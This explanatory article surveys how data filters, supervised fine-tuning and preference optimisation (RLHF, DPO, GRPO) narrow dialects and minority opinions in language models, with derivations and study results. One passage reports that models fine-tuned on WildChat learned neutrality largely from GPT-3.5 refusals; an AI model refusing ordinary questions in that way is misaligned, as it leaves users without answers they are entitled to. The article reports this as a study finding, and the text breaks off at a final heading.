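In the newer audit, a classifier identified 447,032 documents as African American Language in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist therefore removed about 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

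However, the classifier often selected documents that weren't in African American Language. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents it selected from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Among the documents it rated most likely to be in the dialect, they found them in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Nearly 15% of the documents in the unfiltered version also overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The 37% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of ordinary writing, lyrics and spam.

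Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They ran them on 235,490 African American Language texts from a lightly filtered web collection and an equal number in mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the mainstream texts higher average scores. The researchers didn't count how many texts each filter would remove, which would depend on the cut-off each developer chose. The African American Language texts were also about a third shorter on average, which may have affected some scores.

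Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers trained with Wikipedia as an approved source. One might have expected these classifiers to penalise African American Language most, because Wikipedia contains little of it.

In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday African American conversation higher than tweets and hip hop lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore suggest that the choice of sources may have more effect than the filters on how training data represent the dialect.

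### Filters and reward models in fine-tuning

The developers of Olmo 3 filtered their fine-tuning data for incomplete answers, heavy repetition, wrong answers and chats tagged as unsafe. They also removed answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep the model writing in English. Each stage removed at most 1% of most datasets.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political balance of the finished data by having two language models classify each text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

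| Olmo 3 dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right-leaning share of political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining data | 3.84% | 2.17% | 36% |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 14% |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 18% |

Right-leaning texts are a minority in all three datasets, and their share is much smaller in the fine-tuning data. The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones.

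The sample of 144,927 SFT texts would need about 1,330 more right-leaning texts, or 0.9% of the sample, to match the balance of the pretraining data. A filter that removed only 1% of the data could have produced this whole gap, but only if almost all the texts it removed were right-leaning, which is unlikely for filters that target repetition and unfinished answers.

The choice of sources and of who writes the answers is a more likely cause. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, the developers took prompts from real users' chats and had another language model, DeepSeek R1, write the answers. Any political lean in those answers would enter the dataset even if filters removed nothing.

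Reward models could have more influence than such filters if developers use them to keep only the highest-scoring answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When the researchers used rules to translate the texts into African American Language, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also scored the mainstream English versions of answers above the translations.

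That preference largely disappeared with human-written text. On 2,365 pairs with both versions written by people, nine reward models preferred African American Language, six preferred mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. The models may have been penalising awkward translations in the first test, since speakers of the dialect had rated the output of some translation rules as only moderately natural. But the second test also had a weakness, because Mire and colleagues gave the models the texts without a prompt, which isn't how reward models normally work.

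*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no uniform penalty. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answers to reasoning problems worded in mainstream English or African American Language. Eight of the models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models scored mainstream English higher for algorithm problems and African American Language higher for logic and planning.

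### From missing texts to missing opinions

Text that mentions a group may not express the views of its members. The sentences about transgender people that a filter removes may defend their rights, attack them or advertise something. If the filter removes mostly attacks, the remaining text becomes more favourable to transgender people even though it mentions them less.

Dialect can be related to stance but isn't the same thing, and removing texts in a dialect may barely change a collection's overall balance of opinion. The C4 blocklist reduced the share of documents identified as African American Language from about 0.11% to 0.08%. If 60% of African American Language documents supported a policy, compared with 40% of all other documents, this reduction would lower support across the whole collection by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The loss would matter more for views that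 hardly anyone outside the community writes about.

Even if a filter removes most texts that express a view, a model may still learn the view from the remaining texts, including those that argue against it. Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions in four pretraining datasets with different degrees of filtering. The positions were very similar across eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. On foreign policy and economics, the less filtered datasets leaned in the same direction as the others, but not equally strongly. Filtering therefore seems to have had little effect on the datasets' overall political direction.

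Filters may have a greater effect on fine-tuning, where a few dozen examples can set a model's stance. Filtering out 0.5% of the roughly 2.3 million SFT examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version would remove about 11,000, which could include every example of an uncommon view.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on a complete dataset, a filtered version, and a random subset the same size as the filtered version. The random subset would separate the effect of losing particular texts from the effect of having less data. They would then compare the average stance and the spread of the models' answers, repeating the training several times to measure chance variation.

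None of the audits above included this experiment, and Ceron and colleagues leave changes to the training data to future work. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering pretraining data for toxicity made models produce less unsafe text but perform worse on benchmarks. Those results don't show how filtering affects a model's opinions.

The experiment looks feasible. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which examines how text about AI affects models' alignment, used 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. A test of one filter could use a much smaller dataset.

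## Why the training objective favours the majority answer

Minority views that survive the votes and filters can still disappear during training. Suppose 60% of the examples about a proposal support it and 40% oppose it. Whether the trained model keeps this split depends on its training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise or maximise. The SFT objective favours copying the split, but the standard objective in preference optimisation favours supporting the proposal in well over 60% of answers, even if the reward model measures annotators' preferences perfectly.

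### What supervised fine-tuning does with a split

By the single-step rule for SFT, a supporting example raises the logit for support by s × (1 − p), and an opposing example lowers it by s × p. Here p is the current probability of support and s is the step size. If a share q of the examples support the proposal, the average change is

q × s × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × s × p = s × (q − p)

The change is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the model settles at p = q, which is 60% in this case. The average loss in SFT is called the cross-entropy, and the model minimises it by copying the proportions in the data.

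Even if a model has learned a 60/40 split in opinion perfectly, its answers can overrepresent the majority. If a developer sets the model to always pick the most likely answer, it gives the majority answer every time. Many developers instead sample at a temperature t, which raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results. A temperature of 1 preserves the 60/40 split, but lower temperatures increase the majority's share, to 69% at 0.5, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1.

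In written answers, temperature applies to each word fragment, so the most likely text may not express the majority stance. Suppose supporting answers have a total probability of 60%, split evenly among three openings, while opposing answers have 40% and all begin the same way. A model that always picks the most likely fragment will then start every answer with the opposing opening.

Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, can also hide the split. Suppose the data contain ten wordings of a question, six with supporting answers and four with opposing ones. A model that can't yet tell the wordings apart learns to give a supporting answer 60% of the time. After more epochs, it may learn which answer goes with which wording and give that answer almost every time. Its answer to a new wording then depends on which of the ten that wording most resembles. If this works like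 a vote among three similar wordings, a new wording gets a supporting answer 65% of the time, which is only slightly more than in the data, but anyone who repeats a single wording will see almost no disagreement.

### From a 60/40 split to a 98% answer

The best-known form of preference optimisation with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the rewards of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the share of annotators who prefer A:

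share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

A 60/40 split among annotators therefore becomes a reward gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The minority view is still represented at this stage, because the size of the gap reflects how divided the annotators were.

The minority answer is lost when the developer trains the language model on these rewards. If the model is trained only to maximise its average reward, it learns to give the higher-scoring answer every time, however small the gap in reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens even when annotators split 51/49.

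Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by a strength b. If the probability of A is p₀ at the start and p after training, the objective is

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − b × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

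At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

r(A) − r(B) = b × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

Dividing by b, taking exponentials and putting in the gap of ln(1.5) gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × 1.5^(1/b)

For the answer that 60% of annotators prefer, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 to the power 1/b. The table shows the probability of that answer.

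| Starting probability | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

With even starting odds and b = 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 58, and entropy falls from 0.97 bits among the annotators to 0.12 bits in the model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically choose b between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% at b = 0.1. DPO has the same optimal solution, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

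A stronger penalty preserves whatever lean the model started with, so it isn't a complete solution. In the first row of the table, b = 1 leaves the majority answer at 14%. Xiao and colleagues show that the model matches the annotators' preferences only if b = 1 and the starting model gives all valid answers equal probability. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a very one-sided starting model leaves one answer with almost no probability after training. Replacing the KL penalty with related measures of difference doesn't remove this bias.

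To see how one-sided real models are, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B. In many pairs, the starting model gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word fragment makes a text less probable. But lopsided pairs of texts don't show that the model is equally lopsided between stances, because many different texts can express the same stance and their probabilities add up.

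### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the reward model learns from every annotator's label. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the majority answer wins every time in the data. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the reward gap grows, even past 0.41.

It also assumes that all answers with the same stance get the same reward. Suppose the reward model gives minority-stance answers an extra 0.5 for better formatting. This outweighs the majority stance's 0.41 advantage, so with b = 0.1 and even starting odds, the minority stance would end up at about 72%. A low b amplifies every difference in reward, including those unrelated to opinion.

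Developers also tend to stop training before the model reaches the ideal solution, which leaves it between its starting point and the figures in the table. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the training target is itself biased.

Finally, some of the 40% may have misread the answers. Favouring the majority then corrects their mistakes, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority can be useful for this reason.

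### Pooling groups that the reward model can't identify

With more than two answers, the one the reward model ranks highest isn't always the one that most annotators prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators' choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything the reward model can't see, such as who is choosing, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

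Suppose annotators compare a supporting, a balanced and an opposing answer and fall into two groups:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Supporting | Balanced | Opposing |
| 45% | Balanced | Opposing | Supporting |

The supporting answer wins 55% of annotators against each of the others, so its Borda count is 55%. The balanced answer wins 45% against the supporting one and 100% against the opposing one, an average of 72.5%. It therefore receives the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the supporting answer. If all three start equally likely and b = 0.1, the balanced answer ends up with a probability of 99.5% and the supporting answer with 0.5%.

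*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This may be one reason assistants so often say that people disagree. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the reward model instead ranks answers by the number of pairwise votes they win (the Copeland rule), and the supporting answer comes first.

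Borda count is also oddly sensitive to near-copies of an answer, which Halpern and colleagues warn can change the ranking. If the developer generates nine versions of the balanced answer in the example instead of one, most of each version's comparisons are ties with the other versions. Each version's count falls to 54.5%, and the supporting answer wins with 55%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

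Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 55% pretend to prefer the opposing answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's count drops to 45% and their favourite wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which in its simplest form picks an annotator at random each time and gives that person's favourite answer. This rule would also match the split among annotators, giving the supporting answer 55% of the time and the balanced one 45%.

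Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need it. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone. Pooling comparisons is harmless when differences between annotators act like the same random noise on every answer. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

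Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a limit on how well one reward model can serve a particular group. Training on pooled comparisons makes the model fit the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. If η is a group's share of the annotators, the distance between the shared reward model's parameters and those that would suit the group is at least

ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

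ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from the others', and D is the upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. The minimum distance grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

One experiment used two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of 2:1, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, about as good as guessing. At 10:1, it was 72% and 42%. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had therefore occurred by the time it made up a third of the annotators.

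### How real reward models score disputed pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every annotator's label should give similar scores to two responses when annotators split 60/40 between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B. They had trained the models separately on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, some with majority labels and others with every individual label.

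The researchers converted the reward gaps for 500 new pairs from each dataset into the probability with which the model favours its preferred answer. A probability of 0.5 means no preference. The table gives the average for pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and for pairs most annotators called a tie.

| Dataset and labels | Agreed winner | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
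| MultiPref, every label | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 0.72 | 0.63 |

When annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better, the reward models still favoured one about as strongly as when annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Another type of reward model, which predicts helpfulness scores directly, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators agreed. The average gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs, and 1.34 on the disputed pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

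Zhang and colleagues also checked whether small reward gaps could identify the disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every label made the models less decisive overall but barely changed their scores.

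The theory assumes many labels for each pair, but these datasets have only three to five. The models must therefore estimate from other pairs how divided people would be, and they give each answer a single score, which cannot represent division separately. Errors in these estimates could have a large effect on training. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1) to a pair with a true split of 60/40, training with b = 0.1 multiplies the starting odds by about 59,000 instead of 58.

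A larger reward model, Skywork's with 27 billion parameters, was no less confident. It averaged 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Few of the disputes in these datasets are political, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about political answers.

### Whether the model should copy the split

Some developers may not want to correct the bias towards the majority answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving the majority answer pleases 60% of users. Giving each answer in proportion to its support pleases only 52% on average, because the majority get their preferred answer 60% of the time and the minority get theirs 40% of the time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues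 whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". A utilitarian standard counts total satisfaction, which can be high even when a minority never sees its view. Proportional answers make more sense if the aim is to show users the range of opinion, or to avoid giving millions of people the same position.

### Rewards with a spread

One proposed fix is to give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a divisive answer could have a high variance. They tested these models on a mix of comparisons made for helpfulness and comparisons made for harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. The method detected the conflict between the two kinds, as the mean rewards explained 53% of the variation in the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% when the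 researchers trained on each kind separately.

They then used the spread to avoid risky answers by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its distribution. A version that divided rewards into categories scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, two points below the standard model's. Applied to opinions, this method could penalise any answer that some annotators disliked and so favour bland answers even more.

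Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by accounting for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. On MultiPref, their model's AUROC for spotting disputed pairs was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority labels. Accuracy at predicting annotators' choices stayed at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached an AUROC of 0.65, but its accuracy was about two points lower than the standard model's.

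An AUROC of 0.62 or 0.65 is still far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing flagged pairs or handling them separately, but removing them would again discard the evidence of disagreement.

### Separating variety from loyalty to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead of the reward. The KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy. The cross-entropy part keeps the model close to text that the starting model finds likely, and the entropy part keeps its answers varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate strengths:

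average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy

For a 60/40 split, the best policy then has odds of

(starting odds)^(b/a) × 1.5^(1/a)

Setting a equal to b gives the standard method. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a model that starts with even odds gives the majority answer 60% of the time. A model that starts with a 10% probability of giving the majority answer ends at 55%, compared with 87% under the standard method at the same b. Soft Preference Learning therefore reduces both the amplification of the majority and the influence of the starting model.

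The same formula suggests why this variety lowers quality. A starting model gives nonsense an extremely low probability, but raising its odds to the power of 0.1 makes nonsense much more likely relative to good answers. A text that was a million times less likely than a good answer becomes only four times less likely, unless the reward model also gives it a lower score. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as *a* approached 1, and that a value between the standard setting and full proportionality worked best, which still leaves some amplification.

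The experiment used Mistral 7B, trained on a dataset of human preferences, to generate 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of measures tested. It beat other sampling methods, which exclude unlikely tokens, on six of the nine. High temperatures often made DPO produce strings that weren't words, while text from Soft Preference Learning degraded more slowly.

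The trade-offs were clearer on mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On hard school-level problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better. For one of the diversity measures, GPT-4o mini rated how much the answers disagreed with each other, which is closer to a test of opinions. But varied answers don't necessarily match the proportions of views in a population.

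Xiao and colleagues had already proposed an entropy-based fix. A pure entropy bonus made models write unnatural text, so they applied it only where the output was reasonably likely under the starting model. In Llama 2 7B with b = 1, this reduced the mismatch between the language model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But average answer length rose from 108 to 254 word fragments, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

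The entropy of the answers also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by this measure a method meant to preserve variety made the text less varied. The greater length may explain some of the better match, because if nearly all answers are about equally long, length no longer makes one far less probable than another.

### Giving groups separate rewards

Chakraborty and colleagues' fix, MaxMin-RLHF, works even if the developer doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. With two simulated groups, every annotator was in the right group after four rounds. The language model then trains in small steps, each using the reward for whichever group is currently worst off.

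In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting model, Tulu 2 7B. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons judged by the majority group's standards and 60% of those judged by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward learned from a 10:1 mix of majority and minority data won 55% and 45%, respectively. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. The minority gained with no visible loss for the majority, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the comparisons.

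Some of these preferences can also be easier to combine than political ones. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both positive and short, but an answer can't both support and oppose a proposal. If two groups want exactly opposite answers, the worst-off group does best when the model gives each answer half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. MaxMin-RLHF would therefore make the model split its answers 50/50 even if the population were split 90/10, which protects the minority but overrepresents it.

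*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes weighting annotators so that the pool matches demographic targets. This can correct a shift caused by unrepresentative recruitment, but reweighting alone doesn't prevent narrowing. If it changes a 60/40 split to 45/55, standard training with b = 0.1 and even starting odds still turns the new 55% majority into 88%. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the earlier choice of whose preferences to collect.

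Developers could also stop compressing everyone's preferences into one ranking. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) sets out three formal conditions for a small set of rankings to represent a large population fairly. A developer could train a separate model for each reward and use the models together, though training and running several models would cost more.

The evidence for these fixes comes mostly from small models, simulated annotators and mathematical proofs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says some of the links between group-aware methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026) says developers had not yet applied such methods to widely available models.

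## What happens when the data contain both sides in known proportions

In theory, SFT copies the split of opinion in its data, and preference optimisation exaggerates it. Two studies tracked models' stances through training in enough detail to check this. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on popular public datasets and estimated which way each dataset leaned. Liu and colleagues built their own datasets, which combined answers from two groups in exact proportions.

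### Stances during ordinary fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies at regular intervals. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

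The researchers compared two datasets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

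These changes roughly match the stances in the data. Among examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The researchers read 500 of the neutral WildChat examples; 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. The models therefore learned much of their neutrality from GPT-3.5's refusals. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

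Neutrality on immigration came close to its peak within the first 9% of the WildChat training steps, but that is still about 64,000 examples. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 updates, with 128 examples per update, so 9% corresponds roughly to the first copy. Few of the examples up to that point can have been about immigration. The change may have happened much earlier, but there was no earlier copy to test.

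### Preference data without disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the resulting models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods:

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** is a common way to do RLHF, with a reward model and a KL penalty.
- **DPO** measures each change relative to the starting model.
- **SimPO**, like DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers, but it ignores the starting model. It tries to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length.

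Stances changed much less during preference optimization than during SFT. In the published results for UltraFeedback, which cover abortion, immigration and climate change, most stance probabilities moved by 0.2 or less. The largest change was a 0.27 rise in support for climate action after SimPO.

The researchers suspected that the data were responsible. They compared the preferred and rejected answers and found that in most pairs, both took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing a model's opinions.

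A Qwen model wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Some models were then trained to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much this training changed the probability of the preferred stance on immigration.

| SFT data | Method | Change in support when support was preferred | Change in opposition when opposition was preferred |
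|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| WildChat | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| WildChat | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | PPO | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| Alpaca | DPO | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Alpaca | SimPO | +0.06 | −0.02 |

The WildChat figures are for Llama 3 3B. The Alpaca figures are less certain, because the paper prints identical changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B on every topic, which is probably a copying error.

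DPO could change a model's stance a lot when it trained on opposed answers. On abortion, the WildChat-trained Llama model was neutral at least 86% of the time before DPO. DPO raised support by 0.84 in one version and opposition by 0.90 in the other.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours and only partly instils the opposite ones. That fits Qwen3 4B, whose support for immigration rose by 0.56 but opposition by only 0.16. It fits Llama less well, whose two changes were similar in size.

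They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT, and attribute this to the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty did allow larger changes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca-trained model moved much further toward opposition under the same method. PPO can only reward answers that the model generates, and a model that almost always stays neutral rarely generates an opposing one. A model that already takes sides may generate enough opposing answers for PPO to reinforce.

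A difference in learning rate also weakens the comparison between methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. These are common settings for each method, so the results are a reasonable guide to ordinary practice, but they don't show that DPO would still change opinions most if all three methods used the same learning rate.

### Eleven mixtures

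Public datasets differ in many ways besides their stances. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the answers. They used OpinionQA questions on which the majority answers differ between Democrats and Republicans, between college graduates and people with at most a high school education, or between evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

The researchers put half the questions for each pair, which they call the covered questions, in the training data and used the other half, the uncovered questions, to test for spillover. The party dataset had 2,500 examples, with 25 wordings of each of 100 covered questions. Its eleven versions ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers.

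The experiment used three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, each trained in five ways. All five began with SFT, which taught the model to answer with an option number. One stopped there, and the other four continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. In this experiment, the model generated eight answers to each prompt. The researchers picked one group's answer as the target, choosing each group in proportion to its share of the mixture, and rewarded the answers that matched it. GRPO then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers did not use a KL penalty.

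To isolate the effect of the last stage of training, the researchers used a 50/50 mixture in every earlier stage, so most models entered the last stage without a strong lean toward either group.

### Measuring amplification

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, among those that match either group:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

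If p is group 1's share of the training examples, amplification is

agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a party dataset with 60% Democratic answers. It gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of the 100 covered questions and the Republican answer to about 28. Amplification was 12 percentage points (0.72 − 0.60). With 40% Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 14 points (0.40 − 0.26).

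The table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unequal mixtures that contained both groups' answers. The highest possible average is 25 points, which a model would reach by always giving the larger group's answer.

| Training | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
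| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and training method. Amplification also appeared when the researchers repeated the party experiment with other random seeds, started from instruction-tuned models or updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. Adding general-knowledge questions reduced it slightly, but five per opinion example reduced it no more than one did.

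Despite the negative scores on uncovered questions, the models' answers to them still moved toward the larger group, but by less than the mixture would suggest. Most of the movement came between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and mixtures more one-sided than that added little.

Spillover was weaker for education than for party or religion. Averaged over the five training methods, amplification on uncovered questions ranged from −18 to −12 points for education, depending on the model, but from −5 to +1 for party. Party opinions may be easier for models to extend because a person's answer to one political question is a good predictor of their answers to others.

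### Whether amplification after SFT is surprising

The SFT result seems to contradict the theory, under which SFT should reproduce the mixture of answers in the training data. Whether the two conflict depends on how those answers were spread over the 25 wordings of each question.

If every wording of a question came with the same answer, a 60% Democratic dataset would contain 60 questions with Democratic answers and 40 with Republican ones. A model that learned them perfectly would score 0.60 on agreement, and a higher score would be surprising.

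However, Liu and colleagues set the proportions across individual examples rather than across questions, so different wordings of the same question evidently came with different answers. They don't say this outright, but their confidence measurements support it. Confidence runs from 0, when a model gives every option the same probability, to 1, when it puts all its probability on one option. After SFT on a 50/50 mixture, average confidence on covered questions was below 0.25. It would have been much higher if each question had always come with the same answer.

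When a question's training answers are mixed, the scoring method alone can produce amplification, because the researchers recorded only the option with the highest probability. Suppose 15 of a question's 25 wordings have the Democratic answer and the model learns this split exactly. The model then gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, but the agreement score counts the question as fully Democratic.

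If the answers were assigned to the wordings at random, a 60% mixture would give about 85 of the 100 questions a Democratic majority. A model that copied its data perfectly would then score 0.85, well above Llama's actual 0.72. Over all eight mixtures, perfect copying would produce about 21 points of amplification, compared with the 15.4 measured after SFT.

Liu and colleagues argue that their scoring method isn't the cause of the amplification, because it remained when they compared the models' full answer distributions with those of the two groups. But this comparison can exaggerate too. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives the first option a 60% probability matches the Democrats exactly, so its agreement score is 1.0 instead of 0.6. This matters because, as they note, the two parties' distributions were similar on many of the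 questions.

The amplification after supervised fine-tuning is therefore compatible with the theory, though users would still see the amplification in a model set to give its most likely answer.

DPO narrowed the probability distribution itself. After SFT and DPO on 50/50 mixtures, average confidence was about 0.7, and it was above 0.9 when GRPO followed. These models had agreement scores near 0.5, which look balanced on their own, but only because the models firmly took one group's side on some questions and the other group's side on the rest.

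Chance differences between questions may explain this. A question with 25 wordings cannot have an equal number of answers from each group. The preference optimisation formula turns a 14 to 11 split into a 92% probability for the more common answer, given even starting odds and the penalty strength of 0.1 used here.

### Why GRPO amplified less

Training that ended with GRPO had the lowest amplification, although in theory GRPO without a KL penalty should make a model always give the larger group's answer.

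Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO runs out of useful comparisons. If all eight answers to a prompt are the same, they receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. DPO makes a model more confident, so identical answers should become more common when GRPO follows it.

If so, the low score reflects resistance to training more than faithful copying. After SFT and DPO on balanced data, a Llama model received GRPO training with no evangelical answers. Its answers still matched the evangelical ones on 15% of the covered religion questions where they matched either group's.

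### Reasoning before answering

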